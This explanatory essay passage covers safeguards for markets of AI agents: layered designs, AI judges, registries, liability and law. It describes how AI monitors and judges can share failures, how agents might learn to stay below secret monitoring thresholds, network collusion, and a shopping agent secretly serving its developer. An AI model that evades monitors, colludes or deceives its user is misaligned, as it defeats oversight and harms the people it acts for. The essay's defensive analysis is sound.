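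Most stock exchanges, for example, process orders one at a time and fill the earliest order at any given price first. When news changes what a share is worth, the fastest trader can buy at the old price before the seller updates it. Trading firms therefore spend heavily to be a fraction of a millisecond faster, which does not make prices more accurate. In 2015, Eric Budish and two colleagues proposed frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects all orders that arrive within a short interval and processes them together. Being first within the interval then brings no advantage, so an agent that learns from its profits would learn to offer a better price instead. The disadvantage is that prices no longer adjust continuously.

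The same rule might help the agents in Microsoft's simulation. A platform could hold all offers for a minute and then show them to the buyer together. Bansal and colleagues' results give some reason to expect this to work. Their strongest models favoured the offer that arrived first, but when they saw three identical businesses in a list of search results, they chose each about equally often. Blocking payment until an agent had read its messages, which helped with group orders in an earlier experiment, works similarly.

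Unlike most market rules, this one doesn't need a market owner. Firm A can program its own agent to wait for several offers before hiring, and if enough buyers' agents do the same, suppliers will have less reason to rush. But Inverso and colleagues report no experiment. Waiting also removes only the reward for speed, so a supplier could still win every time by describing its work dishonestly or using stolen data to offer the lowest price.

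## Layered designs, outside law and the choice of values

A buyer's agent that waits for several offers changes one rule of a market. Tomašev and colleagues, the Google DeepMind researchers behind the patchwork hypothesis, want to design nearly all the rules together. They propose 27 safeguards in four layers, so that a problem that gets past one layer will usually face another. Many of the safeguards don't exist yet, and the proposal includes no test of how they would work together.

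### The DeepMind design

The market design layer sets the rules of trade. Agents deal with one another inside a controlled environment and can reach the open internet, banks and critical infrastructure only through monitored channels. To enter, an agent needs a cryptographic ID in a central directory, linked to its verified legal owner. It also registers a role, such as data analyst, and can use only the tools and data for that role. A tamper-resistant ledger records its transactions. If activity surges, circuit breakers slow trading or, in an emergency, stop it. Agents also pay for some of the harm they do to others. For example, an agent would pay a high fee for adding text to a shared database if 95% of that text repeated what was already there, because the repetition makes everyone else's searches worse.

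Baseline safety covers each agent. Before entry, an agent must meet minimum standards, such as resisting attacks and shutting down when an authorised overseer tells it to. It must also be recertified as the tests improve. For monitoring, software checks the whole network for collusion or sudden jumps in ability, and trained people investigate and intervene. The exact thresholds stay secret because agents might otherwise learn to stay just below them. Regulation adds legal liability, technical standards, insurance, limits on concentrated power and international agreements.

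### One invented report

Suppose firm B plans to sell the bicycle-shop owner a solvency report with invented figures. B first has to register its agent and the agent's legal owner. If the market banned that legal owner last month, the directory should show the ban, unless the legal owner has paid someone else to register. B takes the role of company researcher and puts down a deposit. Its agent passes the entry tests, which check that it resists hijacking and shuts down on command, because a dishonest firm can run an agent that does both.

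The shop's agent then orders a report for $40. A smart contract, a program that releases money when set conditions are met, holds the payment. The contract can't tell whether the report is sound, so an AI judge reads it and passes or fails it. If the ledger has no record of B querying firm C for the filings, B probably made up the figures. But if B bought the filings and then changed two numbers, the judge has to compare the report with the originals to catch the change.

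If the judge passes the report, B gets its money. The design also calls for a person to approve outputs that affect the outside world, but here that person is probably the shop owner, who ordered the report because she couldn't assess the supplier herself. Monitoring software is unlikely to detect one $40 fraud, though it might flag 400 reports with the same profit margin. If the owner eventually complains, investigators can trace the report through the ledger, give her B's deposit and revoke B's credentials.

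The design may handle honest mistakes better. If several hundred shops began cancelling orders because of C's out-of-date record, a circuit breaker could pause the cancellations until someone checked the record.

### Do the layers fail separately?

Tomašev and colleagues expect the layers to be robust enough if their failures are "largely uncorrelated". Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show why this condition matters. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, but once in ten times if they always fail together. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many ways of failing.

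*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a software engineering experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which programs that different people had written to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. It also cites evidence that AI models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable.

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured the problem for checks on agents' actions. The test included 560 actions that a check should have blocked. One check was a set of 174 text-matching rules, and the others were language models acting as judges.

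| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Expected joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and an AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two AI judges | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Yang expresses this as a number of independent checks by dividing the logarithm of the joint miss rate by the logarithm of the average (geometric mean) miss rate. For the two judges, ln 0.052 / ln 0.105 is about 1.3, so the second judge added about a third of what an independent check would have. The rules and the judge together were equivalent to about two independent checks.

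A check's accuracy on its own was a poor predictor of how much it added to the other checks. Yang improved the rules enough to cut their misses by a fifth, but the judges between them already caught all the additional cases. Some of the judges' shared misses may be hard cases, and Yang couldn't determine how many.

The rules missed 52.9% of a set of actions from a less familiar domain, even though nobody in this test was trying to beat the checks. Someone who could read the rules would get even more actions past them.

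These results raise a concern about the DeepMind design, which gives AI models several of the main jobs. One judges whether a supplier has fulfilled its contract, another decides whether the supplier forfeits its deposit, and others look for malicious messages. If these models are similar, a report that fools one may also fool the others.

The layers also all depend on the directory. Suppose each of four layers independently misses 10% of bad suppliers, but none stops a supplier with a stolen identity. If 2% of bad suppliers have one, about 2% get through, compared with 0.01% if every identity were genuine. Adding more AI judges wouldn't reduce that 2%. A deposit, an exact rule and a customer who can sue are more likely to fail on different occasions, though a stolen identity also weakens the lawsuit.

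### Is it still an open market?

Whoever ran DeepMind's directory could set rules for every participant, so the market would be gated even if it admitted every applicant who passed the tests.

One can reply that roads are open even though drivers need a licence. It then matters who issues the licences. Tomašev and colleagues mention an arrangement in which governments license private firms that compete to certify agents. Competition makes it harder for one certifier to shut out a commercial rival, but suppliers will look for the most lenient certifier, so somebody has to police the certifiers, as browser makers police the organisations that issue website certificates.

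The proposal acknowledges that central control is dangerous because powerful people, or the network of agents itself, could capture the directory and disable the safeguards or turn them against others. *Institutional AI* (2026) offers a partial remedy, a public "governance graph" that holds the rules and a record of violations and sanctions outside the agents. Regulators could inspect it without seeing any supplier's code. This would make abuse easier to spot, but whoever runs the software that applies the sanctions could still abuse it.

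*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) questions whether central registries can grow large enough and favors many hubs where agents bid for work and buyers check the agents' digital certificates. Having many hubs spreads power more widely, but a supplier that one hub rejects can try another.

Suppliers can also stay out of the DeepMind design and keep selling directly, without tests, a deposit or a judge. The design constrains B only if buyers refuse to trade outside it or a government requires them to.

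### SingularityNET and the case for open networks

Ben Goertzel, the founder of SingularityNET, would rather have no central owner. SingularityNET's 2017 whitepaper described a market in which anyone could sell AI services and AI systems could hire one another, with payment in the network's own token. Ratings would help buyers avoid bad suppliers. A foundation would govern at first and gradually hand decisions to token holders.

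The marketplace opened in 2019 but stayed small, and most agents now use protocols that came from Anthropic and Google. In 2024 SingularityNET's token holders voted to merge their currency with those of two other projects, Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol, but Ocean left the alliance the following year. Goertzel now presents the platform mainly as a foundation for Hyperon, his team's attempt at general AI, meant to run on many ordinary computers with no central controller. The marketplace therefore offers little evidence on whether token holders can enforce values among thousands of suppliers.

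Goertzel argued in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1* (August 2026) that an open network is the safest route to advanced AI. He reasons that if general AI can run on scattered, ordinary hardware, governments can't control it by watching a few data centres, so the choice is between kinds of open network. He prefers one whose reasoning anyone can inspect, with thousands of people looking for faults. Its aims would blend those of its participants, and he expects that blend to be closer to the public good than a company's pursuit of profit or a state's pursuit of power.

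The argument assumes that a technical approach will succeed, but so far the strongest models still come from companies with huge data centres. Its claim about inspection applies more to Hyperon than to open markets in general, because under A2A a thousand volunteers would see no more of firm B's work than firm A does.

Goertzel acknowledges other weaknesses. Large token holders can take over where votes depend on wealth. Open defence may also come too late against an engineered virus, which nobody can call back once it is released. He still considers a secretive company or state more dangerous, because outsiders cannot see what it is doing or correct it.

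### How a fork leaves the rules behind

A fork is a copy of a project that somebody develops separately. Open-source licences allow forks, which is how Gab could take Mastodon's code without its moderation. On a blockchain, people can copy the records too. In 2016 a thief took about $50 million worth of Ethereum's currency from an investment fund. Most participants adopted a new version of the ledger that returned the money. A minority objected to altering the ledger and continued using the original, now called Ethereum Classic, on which the thief kept the coins.

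People who fork a system can therefore escape almost any of its rules or verdicts, but they can't force other participants to join them. Ethereum Classic's currency has been worth only a small fraction of Ethereum's. Similarly, suppliers banned from a registry could copy its software and open a registry without the ban, but they would start with few customers. That would be a serious loss for a research service, but a much smaller one for a seller of phishing emails, whose customers will follow it.

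With very capable AI, Goertzel worries that someone could copy part of the network, remove its good aims and run it alone. Goertzel, in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2*, therefore wants forks to be weak. If Cap(W) is what the whole network W can do, Fork(W) is the most an attacker could extract or rebuild with a given budget and time, and θ is the level at which a copy becomes catastrophically dangerous, the goal is

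Fork(W) < θ < Cap(W).

The method divides the part of the system that chooses its next step of reasoning among several computers. To split the number 42 among three computers, for instance, one can give two of them random numbers and the third whatever brings the total to 42. Real systems use arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so no single share reveals anything. Cryptographers have ways to compute with such shares without putting them together. The computers could then jointly choose the next step, and a thief who copied one computer would get only a meaningless fragment.

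This is still a proposal. Goertzel notes that an attacker might train an imitation on the network's answers, create enough false identities to control a majority of the shares, or find the secret carelessly left in a log file. The protection is also weakest when the network is new, and it doesn't stop legitimate participants who agree to misuse the system.

It also has a political drawback. In an open network, members who think that large token holders have captured it can threaten to fork. If nobody can usefully copy the network, members lose that threat and depend more on good governance, which Goertzel calls an unsolved problem. The proposal would change little for ordinary services. Firm B, for example, has its own research software and can leave the network without copying it.

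### Who pays when a chain of agents goes wrong

Courts can compel people who never agreed to a market's rules, but they first have to decide who is responsible. Suppose the shop owner cancels her order because of B's invented report and loses $5,000. She contracted with firm A, A with B, and B with C. Software contracts often limit liability to roughly what the customer paid. On those terms B would owe A at most $40, and if A's contract promised her no more than that, she would bear the other $4,960. Courts often refuse to apply such limits to deliberate fraud, but somebody would first have to find B and prove the fraud.

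*Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes "liability firebreaks" for long chains, which are set points where an agent must either accept responsibility for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the user for new authority. If A accepted responsibility, the owner could claim her $5,000 from a company she has heard of, and A would have a strong reason to choose its suppliers carefully. A would also charge more, or refuse to hire small suppliers that couldn't reimburse it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest borrowing from company law, which lets a victim sue a firm without working out which employee was at fault. However, four independent firms have no common owner to sue.

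Agency law, which governs people who act for others, is an older model. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) explains that a human agent may do what the client asked and whatever else the agent reasonably understands the job to require. An agent who has permission to spend $100 on a delivery but spends $150 may have to pay the extra $50. An AI agent has no money and punishment doesn't deter it, so its user or a company has to pay instead.

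Agency law also requires loyalty. If a shopping agent finds a record player for $425 but buys one for $450 because the agent's developer has a deal with the seller, the user gets what she asked for, within her budget, and may never learn that she overpaid. A human agent who did this would break the law. Riedl and Desai want developers to train agents to be loyal to their users and to disclose whom they represent. Disclosure also helps the seller, who can then check whether the buyer can pay. But loyalty alone won't protect outsiders, since a loyal agent might buy stolen data for a client who wanted it cheaply.

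### What the statutes cover

Several recent laws seem relevant to a market of AI services, yet the bicycle-shop purchase falls outside the main duties of all of them.

| Law | Who has duties | Why it misses the purchase |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, trader rules | Platforms where consumers buy from traders | The owner buys as a business, and A's agent calls B directly |
| EU AI Act, supply-chain rules | Providers of high-risk AI and their suppliers | The report assesses a company, not a person |
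| EU Product Liability Directive | Makers of defective products, including software | The loss is purely financial |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the largest models | None of the four firms has trained such a model |

Under the Digital Services Act, a consumer marketplace must collect a trader's name, address, payment details and proof of identity. It must make reasonable efforts to check them, and it must suspend traders who don't correct false information. Consumers must be able to see who is selling to them. These rules would suit a shop for AI services, but they exempt most platforms with fewer than 50 staff, and a catalogue that only links to suppliers elsewhere may not count as a place of sale.

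The AI Act covers more of the chain when a system is high-risk, as B's generally would be if it assessed the creditworthiness of a person instead of a company. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) explains that Article 25(4) would then require B and the suppliers of its tools and components to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help B needs to comply. A company also takes on the provider's responsibilities if it puts its name on someone else's high-risk system or repurposes an ordinary system for a high-risk use, according to the European Commission's *Article 25*.

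The European Commission's *Recital 89* exempts free and open-source tools and components, but not general-purpose AI models, from these supply-chain duties. The exemption is sensible for a volunteer who publishes a skill and can't sign an agreement with every company that uses it. But much of the agent market relies on such components, so a firm that builds a high-risk service from them has to meet its own obligations with no guarantee of help from their developers.

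Most of this isn't in force yet. The rules for credit scoring and similar uses start to apply on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). The EU postponed both in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. The first of these standards, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendments mostly bought time and left the law's excessive demands in place.

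The revised Product Liability Directive, which EU countries must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It can make the maker of a faulty component liable along with the maker of the finished product. However, it compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for bad business decisions.

In the United States, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, require the largest model developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Both laws are about catastrophic harm. They could bind the developer of the model that B uses, but they do not require registries, payment firms and sellers of ordinary services to check one another.

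Under older law, the threat of a lawsuit can still push a marketplace to police its suppliers, even where no statute requires it to. When the jeweller Tiffany sued eBay over counterfeits, eBay won, and Riedl and Desai credit the win to its systems for finding fakes, including the almost $20 million a year it spent on trust and safety. A registry that ignored specific complaints would be in a weaker position.

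Rules are harder to enforce against suppliers abroad. The AI Act applies to a foreign provider if people use its system's output in the EU, but a regulator can't easily collect a fine from a firm with no office, assets or representative there. For physical goods, the authorities can often hold an importer responsible. A remote AI service may have no importer, and if it takes payment in stablecoins, there may be no local bank for the authorities to give orders to. In practice, officials would have to act against firm A, a platform or another local company that deals with the supplier. Tomašev and colleagues want international agreements that leave no safe havens, but a supplier could avoid the rules by operating from a single country that doesn't join or doesn't enforce them.

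### Whose values?

Someone also has to decide what the rules should be. The choice matters most for contested values, but even a minimum rule needs interpretation, as the dispute over fake bikini pictures showed.

Private gatekeepers can act quickly and change a rule that works badly. Apple got xAI to restrict Grok months before Virginia and Oregon sued. Where people have a real choice of gatekeeper, a company can set strict rules without imposing them on everyone. But nobody elects Apple or Visa, and choice doesn't protect people when every alternative depends on the same two card networks. A gatekeeper's interests can also differ from the public's. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) points out that an AI system can serve its operator perfectly and still do harm if the operator's goals conflict with other people's. The same conflict can arise for a store that earns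 a commission on the apps it polices.

Public law has a better claim to legitimacy, at least in a democracy. Legislators have to defend their rules in public, courts can hear both sides, and the law can protect a person who never used the service. But the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the last of its rules will apply in 2028, by which time the market may look quite different. Governments can also misuse their power, so people who want a legal ban on nudify apps may not want officials to decide which apps can report on immigration raids.

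A third possibility is to let many communities set their own rules above a common minimum. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) argues for "many legitimate centers of oversight" instead of a single point of moral control. It distinguishes guidance users have chosen from guidance someone else imposes for their own good. A religious school and an adult-film company could use the same protocols with different catalogues and agents. This approach suits contested values well, and Bluesky's labels and the alternative app stores show that parts of it are technically possible.

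The common minimum is the difficult part, because someone has to interpret it. If each community interprets it separately, forbidden services will gather in the most permissive one. If one body interprets it for all of them, that body has much of the power the arrangement was supposed to spread. Software won't remove the need for judgement. Edelman and colleagues warn that AI moderators working from written rules may ban members of minorities for reclaiming slurs used against them.

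Communities still seem the best of the three for choices that mainly affect their own members, provided that people can leave. But when a community votes to allow nudify services, the woman in the photograph has no vote. A public law that she can invoke has a stronger claim to set that minimum than any private catalogue, even if it depends on app stores, model suppliers and payment companies to be effective.
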